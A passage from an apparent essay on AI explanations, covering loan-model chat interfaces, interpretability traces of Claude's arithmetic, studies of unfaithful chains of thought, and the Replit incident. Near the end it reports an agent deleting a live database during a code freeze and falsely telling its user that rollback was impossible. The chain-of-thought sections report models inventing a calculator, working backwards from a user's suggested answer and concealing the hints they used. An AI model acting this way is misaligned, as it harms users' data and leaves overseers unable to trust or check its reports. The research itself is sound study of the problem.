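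These results show that the explanations were plausible, but they are not evidence of faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales do not necessarily reveal how an agent makes decisions. Human players made the moves in the videos, so the explanations had no agent's decision to describe. The network would also produce a sentence for a move an agent had made at random.

People's preference for the complete version is another reason for caution. Ehsan and colleagues found that a learning agent could play the game well when given only a limited area around the frog. An explanation based on the whole board could therefore mention a log that had played no part in the agent's choice, and the complete version was more likely to do this. Some participants wanted to use its explanations for repairs. One chose the complete version for a robot that had made a mistake because "I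 could then fix a problem within that reasoning".

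## A loan-approval model: conversation compared with a dashboard

The *Frogger* network produced plausible sentences without access to the decisions it was describing. Programs that learn from data now help decide who gets a loan. They also have no rules or plans to use as explanations, only numbers learned from past applications, so researchers compute explanations from outside by changing an applicant's details and seeing how the prediction changes.

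The results are usually charts arranged in dashboard tabs. Several groups have added a chat interface so that people without technical training can ask for what they want. Trials differ on how much this helps, partly because they measured different things.

### Three explanations of one applicant

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses the example of Alex, who has applied for a higher credit card limit. A small neural network takes six facts about him, such as how often he pays on time, and gives him a score of 31.

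Feature attribution divides the responsibility for a score among the facts, or features, that went into it. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the model used only two features and that the average score was 45. SHAP reveals Alex's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes:

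| Order | Change due to payment rate | Change due to number of loans |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rate first | 45 to 35: −10 | 35 to 31: −4 |
| Number of loans first | 43 to 31: −12 | 45 to 43: −2 |
| Average | −11 | −3 |

The two averages add up to the 14-point difference between Alex and the average applicant. Six features can be ordered in 720 ways, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, so programs estimate the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose estimation methods assume that features are independent. That assumption is doubtful in lending, where people with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans.

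A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies across all applicants. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction changes for a single applicant. For Alex, the program keeps the other five features fixed, tries every payment rate and plots the scores. The averaged plot can mislead, because a feature that helps half the applicants and hurts the other half may produce a flat line.

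A minimal-change explanation is a counterfactual explanation that gives the smallest set of changes that would alter the result. One for Alex might be that he would score 50 if he paid on time more often and closed one loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed such explanations partly to help people contest automated decisions, and does not try to show how the model works inside. These explanations are also harder to follow than they look. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones.

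Xuan and colleagues asked people four questions about Alex, and no single explanation answers them all:

| Question | SHAP | Minimal change | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on his score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his current payment rate help or hurt him? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher payment rate raise his score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to score 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

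SHAP has a "no" in the third row because it doesn't show whether a slightly higher payment rate would help Alex. He lost 11 points compared with the average applicant because of his rate, but the model might respond only above some threshold. The last "yes" applies only to changes in one feature at a time, which is all an ICE curve covers. Everyone Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that they could add the effects of several curves together, which is often wrong for a neural network.

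### From a typed question to a result

An early example of a chat layer is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues built for any model that works on tables of data. They described it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), and the work appeared in a journal in 2023.

A language model first translates the user's question into a command. For a model that predicts diabetes, a user might ask which two features matter most for people over 30. The command would use the operations `filter` to select those people and `topk` to rank the features. TalkToModel then runs the command and puts the results (here, blood glucose and a measure of family history) into a ready-made sentence. Other operations find counterfactuals, list the diabetes model's mistakes or reuse the group of people from the previous question, so the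 user can ask more about "them".

TalkToModel also tests its explanations for faithfulness. It computes several feature attributions, slightly changes the features that each one ranks highest, and measures how much the prediction shifts. If an attribution is faithful, these small changes should shift the prediction a lot, so TalkToModel shows the user the attribution that produces the largest shift.

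The system was weakest at translating questions into commands. The best version produced exactly the right command for 76.8 per cent of test questions about diabetes and 63.5 per cent of those about credit. Because the system could generate only valid commands, a misunderstood question would usually lead to a correct answer to a different question rather than an error message. The ready-made sentences gave users some protection because they restated the group and feature the answer was about.

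Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning. The healthcare workers correctly answered 91.8 per cent of the questions they attempted with TalkToModel and 66.1 per cent with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Participants could look up the answer to each question, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The study shows that chat made information easier to find, but it did not test whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

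Newer systems replace the specially trained translator with a general language model. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes one for a heart disease model. Its language model chooses from 20 functions but never receives the results. Fixed templates display them, so the language model cannot misreport a number, though it can still call the wrong function. When a question did not specify a patient, some of the language models tested picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user.

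The user study had only five participants, but it shows how each interface can mislead. Participants were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, which displayed the rankings for that patient and for patients in general side by side, all five gave the most important feature for patients in general. With the chat, four of the five answered correctly. However, one participant thought that Gemini, the language model running the chat, was making the heart disease predictions, and someone who believes that can't judge how reliable the predictions are.

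### Loan decisions with a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether chat helps people make better decisions ("XAI" means explainable AI). Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, each with 11 features, including income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the model's prediction and decided again. The researchers had picked applications so that the model was right on seven of the ten. In two of its three mistakes, the model rejected a creditworthy applicant.

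Five groups of about 61 people saw the same predictions with different support:

- No explanations.
- A dashboard with five kinds of explanation: partial dependence, SHAP, minimal change, a tool for trying out altered applications, and a path through a decision tree.
- A chat offering the same five through buttons and menus.
- The same chat, steered towards the three features that the person had named as most important in their first decision.
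- A chat run by GPT-4, which let people type anything, chose a method and described the result in its own words.

To measure over-reliance, He and colleagues counted how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the model was wrong. They also counted how often people switched when they were wrong and the model was right. A person who relies on a model sensibly does well on both measures.

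| Average result | No explanations | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
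| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four groups with explanations were much more likely to abandon a correct answer than the group without. The GPT-4 group was also significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and all averaged below the 70 per cent they would have got by copying the model every time. The GPT-4 group took nearly three times as long as the group with no explanations.

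The paper's abstract reports that chat improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the paper's tests do not support this. Participants' ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats with buttons. These three groups scored higher than the group without explanations on one of three trust scales, which covers how understandable and predictable the system seems, but the chats again did not differ significantly from the dashboard.

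He and colleagues also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the three features that people named as most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations, although the GPT-4 group had asked for SHAP explanations more often than people using the button chats. The measure is flawed because someone who deliberately judged an application on different grounds from the model would also score badly, but it is hard to see why that would be more common with GPT-4.

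The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan, so the result needs repeating. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of five pence for each correct decision. A loan officer might take more care or have less time.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the model, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises, people were confident that they knew how things such as zips and bicycles work until they had to explain the mechanism in detail.

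Michael Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who had seen explanations of an AI model felt they understood its behaviour, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links this illusion of understanding both to over-reliance and to dismissing good advice.

A fluent chatbot could plausibly strengthen the illusion, because it answers each question clearly and nothing prompts the user to test what they have learned. He and colleagues did not measure this directly, which would have meant asking people to explain the model and then rate their understanding again. Their indirect evidence is mixed. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the important features were more likely to give up correct answers and were no more accurate overall, which is consistent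 with the illusion. But people whose chosen features matched the model's were also more likely to give up correct answers, to about the same degree, even though they were more accurate overall. Some over-reliance may therefore come from learning to judge applications as the model does, including when it is wrong.

Static explanations can have the same effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes experiments in which explanations based on rules or examples made people rely more on incorrect predictions without significantly improving their performance. It also cites a survey that found that the results of such studies were often inconsistent.

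### When dialogue did better

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024). They recruited 200 people online to learn about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first guessed the income of several people from facts such as age and occupation. They then studied the model's predictions for similar people. One group read all the explanations in a report, while the other clicked on questions to get the same explanations one at a time in a chat window. Finally, both groups predicted how the model would classify the people from the first round, with no explanations to consult.

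The dialogue group predicted the model's decisions significantly better (p ≈ 0.004), although the groups had not differed significantly in the first round. Its members did not feel they understood the model better than the other group did, and they were no more confident. Those who improved most asked more questions about individual features, typically after asking which features mattered most.

Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a meaningless feature they had planted as an attention check. This is a reasonable way to catch careless participants, but it may also have removed some whom the explanations had failed to help.

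This result is compatible with the loan experiment. Suppose a model rejects a creditworthy applicant because she has no credit history. Someone who has learned how much weight the model gives to credit history will predict the rejection and so succeed in Mindlin's test. In He's experiment, the same person succeeds only by noticing the mistake. Knowing how the model behaves may help with that, but the person also needs an independent view of who is likely to repay.

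The interfaces differed too. Mindlin's dialogue used fixed questions and answers, so it was much closer to He's button chat, which was not significantly worse than the dashboard, than to the GPT-4 chat. Mindlin's comparison group also had to read everything at once, while He's dashboard let people open one explanation at a time. The dialogue may have helped because people could choose what to look at, which a dashboard also allows.

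Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, measured both kinds of success in the same 42 people. Participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately poor model. They all had charts of how the model used each feature. One group could also ask a chatbot based on a language model, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. The chatbot made no significant difference. Its users answered 50 per cent of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the other group, and found 34 per cent of the model's weak spots, compared with 31 per cent. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, perhaps because they already knew that few people cycle in high winds. The pilot had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

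### Correcting what people read into a chart

Xuan and colleagues looked more closely at how people misunderstand explanations. They showed nine people with no training in machine learning the three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time, and asked the four questions about each. They mostly read the charts correctly, but when a chart did not contain the answer, they usually didn't notice and worked one out from their own assumptions. All nine treated the shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important the feature was. Seven assumed that the features in the minimal change had mattered most.

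Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". A chart doesn't show how it was made, which does no harm until a reader tries to learn more from it than it can support. The reader then needs the missing details to realise that the answer isn't in the chart.

Showing all three explanations on a dashboard did not reliably help. People tended to settle on a favourite chart and use the others to confirm what they already thought. An ordinary chatbot, which answered each question with the right kind of explanation, did not reliably correct them either. After reading about SHAP, one participant still insisted on reading the feature ranking from the ICE curve, and nobody had explained why that was a mistake.

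Explanation Navigator adds this missing step. It holds a description of each kind of explanation, covering its purpose, how a program produces it and what people cannot conclude from it. When a user asks a question, the system goes through four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it tells the user why.
4. It shows an explanation that can answer the question, and leaves the first one visible.

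If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, Explanation Navigator explains that the curve shows how the score would respond to changes in one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then displays the SHAP values. The Program Enhancement Advisor could repair an explanation because it had a record of what each sentence was for. Explanation Navigator does something similar with charts, but it can correct a misreading before the user complains because it can detect the misreading from the user's question.

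To test this, Xuan and colleagues ran an online study with 316 people. Each person saw either SHAP or ICE charts. One group had only the charts and a short note, a second had a chatbot that performed the first three steps, and a third had the full system. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then worked without a chatbot to answer ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

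| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot explains limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: the six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE: the six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP: all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE: all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

These improvements are large, and they lasted at least a few minutes after the chatbot was removed. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of chart. They would have fallen if the system had merely taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. Extra time probably accounts for some of the gain, since people with only the charts finished in 10 minutes and the others took about 16. It does not explain why the full system did better than the one that only explained limits, because those two groups took almost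 the same time.

People in all three groups rated the charts about equally easy to understand. Those who misread most of the unanswerable questions therefore had little sense that anything was wrong, as the illusion of explanatory depth would predict.

The online study did not include an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that Explanation Navigator is better than one comes from the nine interviews. Participants in the online study also made no decisions about applicants and had no wrong predictions to catch. Someone who knows what conclusions a SHAP chart can support may still accept a wrong rejection, so He's test would be a good next step for this system.

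### Tone, timing and persona

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that research has concentrated too much on the content of explanations. They write that in a conversation, a system's tone, timing and apparent personality all affect how people take what it tells them. They support this with three scenarios, partly based on earlier studies, but report no experiment of their own.

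In one example, a 72-year-old called Margaret asks her medication app why it is worried about her. It lists how often she has reported fatigue, her average blood pressure and an "adherence score" of 61 per cent. The list is accurate, but she finds it confusing and doesn't mention it to her doctor. Mathur and Desai suggest that the app could have spread the explanation over several turns and invited questions.

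The loan experiment supports their general claim that delivery matters. The dashboard and the GPT-4 chat drew on the same five methods, yet people kept a correct answer 29 per cent of the time with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the chat. However, the more natural conversation produced the worse result. It also differed from the dashboard in several ways, including free typing and longer answers, so tone may have had little to do with the result.

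The evidence on adapting to the user is mixed. Steering the chat towards the features people cared about made no significant difference to their trust or to how sensibly they relied on the model. Explanation Navigator helped by responding to misunderstandings as they appeared, as Mathur and Desai recommend. But its benefit seems to have come from the information it gave about the charts, and nothing in the study suggests that a friendlier version would have done better.

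Mathur and Desai recognise the danger in another scenario, in which a travel assistant tells a man called David that it chose a destination because he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those factors affected the choice or the assistant put the explanation together afterwards. Mathur and Desai also ask whether a warm persona would make people more or less willing to challenge an explanation than an authoritative one. None of these trials varied the persona while keeping the content the same. A trial that did so would need to include some wrong predictions, because otherwise greater trust would look like an improvement.

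## A language model's account of its own arithmetic

In the loan systems, one program made the prediction and other software explained it. When someone asks a chatbot how it reached an answer, the same language model produces both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation may seem more reliable.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared how a model did a sum with how it said it had done it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Their trace of how the model did the sum showed that it had not carried anything.

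### Two paths to 95

The model worked along two paths at the same time. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out only the last digit:

```
rough size:  about 36 + about 60    ->  about 92
last digit:  ends in 6 + ends in 9  ->  ends in 5

---------
together:                               95
```

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together give the answer.

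For the last digit, the model uses what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table. It has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

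Other language models seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that they add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that does several additions in parallel, each of which gives only the remainder when the answer is divided by a particular number. For 6 + 8, it computes remainders of 0, 4 and 4 for division by 2, 5 and 10, and combines these with other remainders.

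### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers. Its artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable replacement for the parts of the model that contain these neurons. The replacement has 30 million "features", each active only occasionally and often in response to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what the addition features respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

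For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another as the model produced its answer. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped similar remaining features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested such hypotheses by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself. For instance, when given a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude writes "Austin". When the researchers swapped the features for Texas with those for California, Claude wrote "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had identified the state as a step towards the capital.

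The researchers also drew a graph for the conversation in which the model explained itself, and found that the same addition features produced its answer of 95. Being in a chat had therefore not made the model switch to the school method.

An attribution graph is a partial execution trace that specialists have to reconstruct, whereas MYCIN produced its history tree simply by running. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Their method also doesn't explain the model's attention, the process that moves information from one part of the text to another, so it cannot show why the model used one part of a prompt and not another. The finding about addition is fairly secure because changing the features changed the results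 as expected. But other models may add differently, and no ordinary user could get such a trace on request.

### Why the model described carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add separately, as training repeatedly adjusted its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nothing required the explanation to match the method, and a model that really did carry the one would probably have given the same explanation.

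The model answers the later question by processing the conversation so far, which now includes "95", and predicting what text should come next, not by repeating the sum and observing the steps. In conversations like this one, that text is usually a description of the school method.

However, the model has slightly more to work with than the words of the conversation. Chat systems usually store some of the activations for earlier text. If they don't, the model computes them again, and the same text produces the same activations, as the online essay *notes on transformer consciousness* points out. The model can use only some of these activations while writing its explanation. *information flow in transformers* explains that later steps in this type of network can reach only part of what earlier steps computed.

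Some experiments show that models sometimes use this information. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when they also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The conversation contained the same words both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers inserted a concept while a model processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, then asked whether anyone had inserted one. The probability of a "yes" rose from about 0.8 per cent to 39.9 per cent.

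This ability is unreliable. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the two best models noticed and named an inserted concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even when the researchers used the most suitable layer and strength. The models may also have made up the rest of what they wrote about the experience. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, found that models can report on a small set of their internal representations but not on most of their processing. The two paths for addition may be part of the processing that models can't report, though this is a guess.

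A model can still read the question, its answer and any working it wrote down. It can add 36 and 59 again to confirm that the answer is right. It can also suggest why someone might have given that answer, as any other reader could. But the only trace of the original calculation in the text is the number 95, which any correct method would produce.

### Is the chain of thought a trace?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. A chain of thought resembles an execution trace because the model writes it in order during the run, and later words can depend on earlier ones. If a model writes down a carried 1 and then uses it, that step is part of how it reached the answer. But the text doesn't record the great deal of computation the model does to produce each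 word.

Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it calculated the square root of 64, as it had written. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph of its internal computation showed no sign of a real calculation.

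In a third example, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user mentioned that they had got 4. The model worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but its written steps presented 0.8 as the cosine and then derived the answer from it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to match.

Most tests of faithfulness use only the text, because tracing features is laborious. In the best-known one, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives their results as 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the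 faithful ones, so a detailed account is not necessarily a more honest one. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He first recorded each model's answers to 498 questions, then added hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it:

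| What the hint told the model | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

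The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference between its two scores to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These results therefore don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025.

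The differences between hints are more informative than the overall rate. Models were more likely to mention using a leaked answer than deferring to a professor. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A chain of thought may therefore reveal obvious misconduct more reliably than it reveals ordinary influences on an answer.

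Users who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they may have been keeping their replies short.

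More recent work looks at activations as well as text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, so the activations already contained signs of what the model would do. Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having another one review its actions and reasoning text. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports signs in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening.

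A chain of thought is still better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards, because it can affect the answer. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people detect bad behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the model's internal computation. But it is a partial trace, and a reader cannot tell from the text which parts are missing.

### Sarkar's case against calling them explanations

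In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) objects to calling a model's statements about its own output "explanations". He contrasts them with methods such as SHAP, which compute an explanation from the model's behaviour. When a user asks a language model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, internal parameters or activations that produced the output. Sarkar argues that the model has no access to this information while writing, so its answer cannot reflect it.

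Asking for an answer and an explanation in the same prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still isn't based on how the model produced that answer. Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He thinks even the word "justification" implies more reflection than takes place.

One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. The lawyer treated the model's second output as independent support for its first, which is the mistake that worries Sarkar, although the question was about the law and not about how the model worked.

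Sarkar's conclusion that accurate explanations are "theoretically impossible" is too strong. The experiments with inserted concepts show that models can sometimes use their earlier activations. He was also writing before reasoning models became common. If a model's answer depended on working it wrote out, it can quote the relevant step, which partly explains the mechanism. His practical warning is still sound, because users cannot tell whether a model is drawing on such information or making something up.

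Sarkar doesn't want models to refuse these questions altogether. Users usually want to know whether an output is correct and how to fix it if it isn't. If a model has written a spreadsheet formula, for example, an explanation of what the formula does is more useful than an account of the model's activations. He suggests that the model should first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, clearly labelled as arguments rather than an explanation of how it produced the answer.

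The school method would have worked well as a justification of 95, because anyone can follow the steps and check the result. The error was in presenting it as the method the model had used. This makes no difference to a user who only wants the right total, but it matters to someone who asks why a coding agent deleted a database and wants to prevent it from happening again.

### Can the explanations predict behaviour?

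A model's explanations might help people predict what it will do next, even if the model cannot observe its own workings. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted an alternative to tests with hints, which become less useful as hints mislead newer models less often.

In one task, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a similar patient from the same dataset, who differed in at most two characteristics. A second model, the predictor, guessed the first model's answer for this patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors.

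They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

```
        accuracy with explanation - accuracy without
gain =  --------------------------------------------
                  1 - accuracy without
```

For example, if the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11 to 36.5 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both human users and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

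But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The gain was only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

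Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation had any advantage over one from a different model that had given the same answer. It did, but the difference was small:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

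The researchers take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage can't come only from rereading a chain of thought, since the Gemma models also showed it and they are not reasoning models. But another model's explanation provided roughly 90 per cent of the gain without access to the first model's workings. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that these explanations are useful than that they describe a mechanism.

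Even the small advantage may have a cause other than self-knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions an experiment in which models seemed to predict their own judgements about language better than those of other models, but similarity between models largely accounted for the difference. A useful next step would be to repeat Mayne's comparison with explanations from a closely related model, such as a version with slightly different training. If those explanations worked just as well, the advantage would not require self-knowledge.

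Prediction is also a weak test of an explanation when different mechanisms usually lead to the same behaviour. Claude would get most sums right with either the school method or the two parallel paths. The two differ mainly in the mistakes they would produce. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 for 36 + 59, while a model whose rough estimate is too high might answer 105. A test of the model's explanation would need to focus on sums it gets wrong.

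A more direct test is to change the mechanism and see whether the explanation changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes this among its criteria for introspection, and also requires that the model could not have inferred the change from its own earlier output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly requires a report to depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. It concludes that a popular type of experiment, in which models learn from examples to classify their own activations, does not meet this condition.

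Researchers could apply this test to the sum by replacing the component for 6 and 9 with the one for two numbers ending in 9, as they did with the journal citation. The model would presumably answer 98. If it then said it had added two nines, it would have to be using its activations, because the question contains only one nine. If it still described adding 6 and 9, or apologised for an arithmetic error, it would probably be basing its explanation on the text.

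*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes checking whether a model uses some of the same internal structure to make a decision and to report on it. This check doesn't require anyone to interpret the report. It could also help evaluate attempts to train models to describe themselves more accurately, since a model might instead learn only to write more convincing explanations.

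## Coding agents asked why they deleted databases

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands, including ones that delete a company's data. The software around the model usually keeps an execution trace, a transcript of the commands and their results. After a deletion, the user can also ask the agent in the same chat why it ran those commands.

In two well-known incidents, the agent gave an answer close to a confession, and some press coverage treated that answer as evidence of what had happened.

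### Replit's agent and the rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. During a code freeze, when nothing in the software is supposed to change, the agent deleted the app's live database of business executives.

Replit confirmed the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a "planning-only" mode, in which users could work with the agent without risking live code.

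Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting a "catastrophic error in judgment" and writing that it had "panicked". According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe. Part of this can be checked, because a transcript would show whether a query had come back empty just before the deletion. Logs don't record panic, though people often use the word to explain mistakes like this one.

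The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. LatestLY reproduces his later posts saying that this was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

The claim about the rollback was probably the most dangerous thing the agent wrote, since Lemkin might have given up on data he could still recover. The claim was about a Replit feature, not the agent's inner workings. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so the agent could have looked it up or said it didn't know. TechTarget reports that Lemkin had already complained about the agent inventing data and lying about a software test, but he seems to have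 believed it this time.

Some reporters did the same. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" confirmed the deletion was irreversible. Those logs seem to have been the agent's chat messages, which Lemkin had shared as screenshots.

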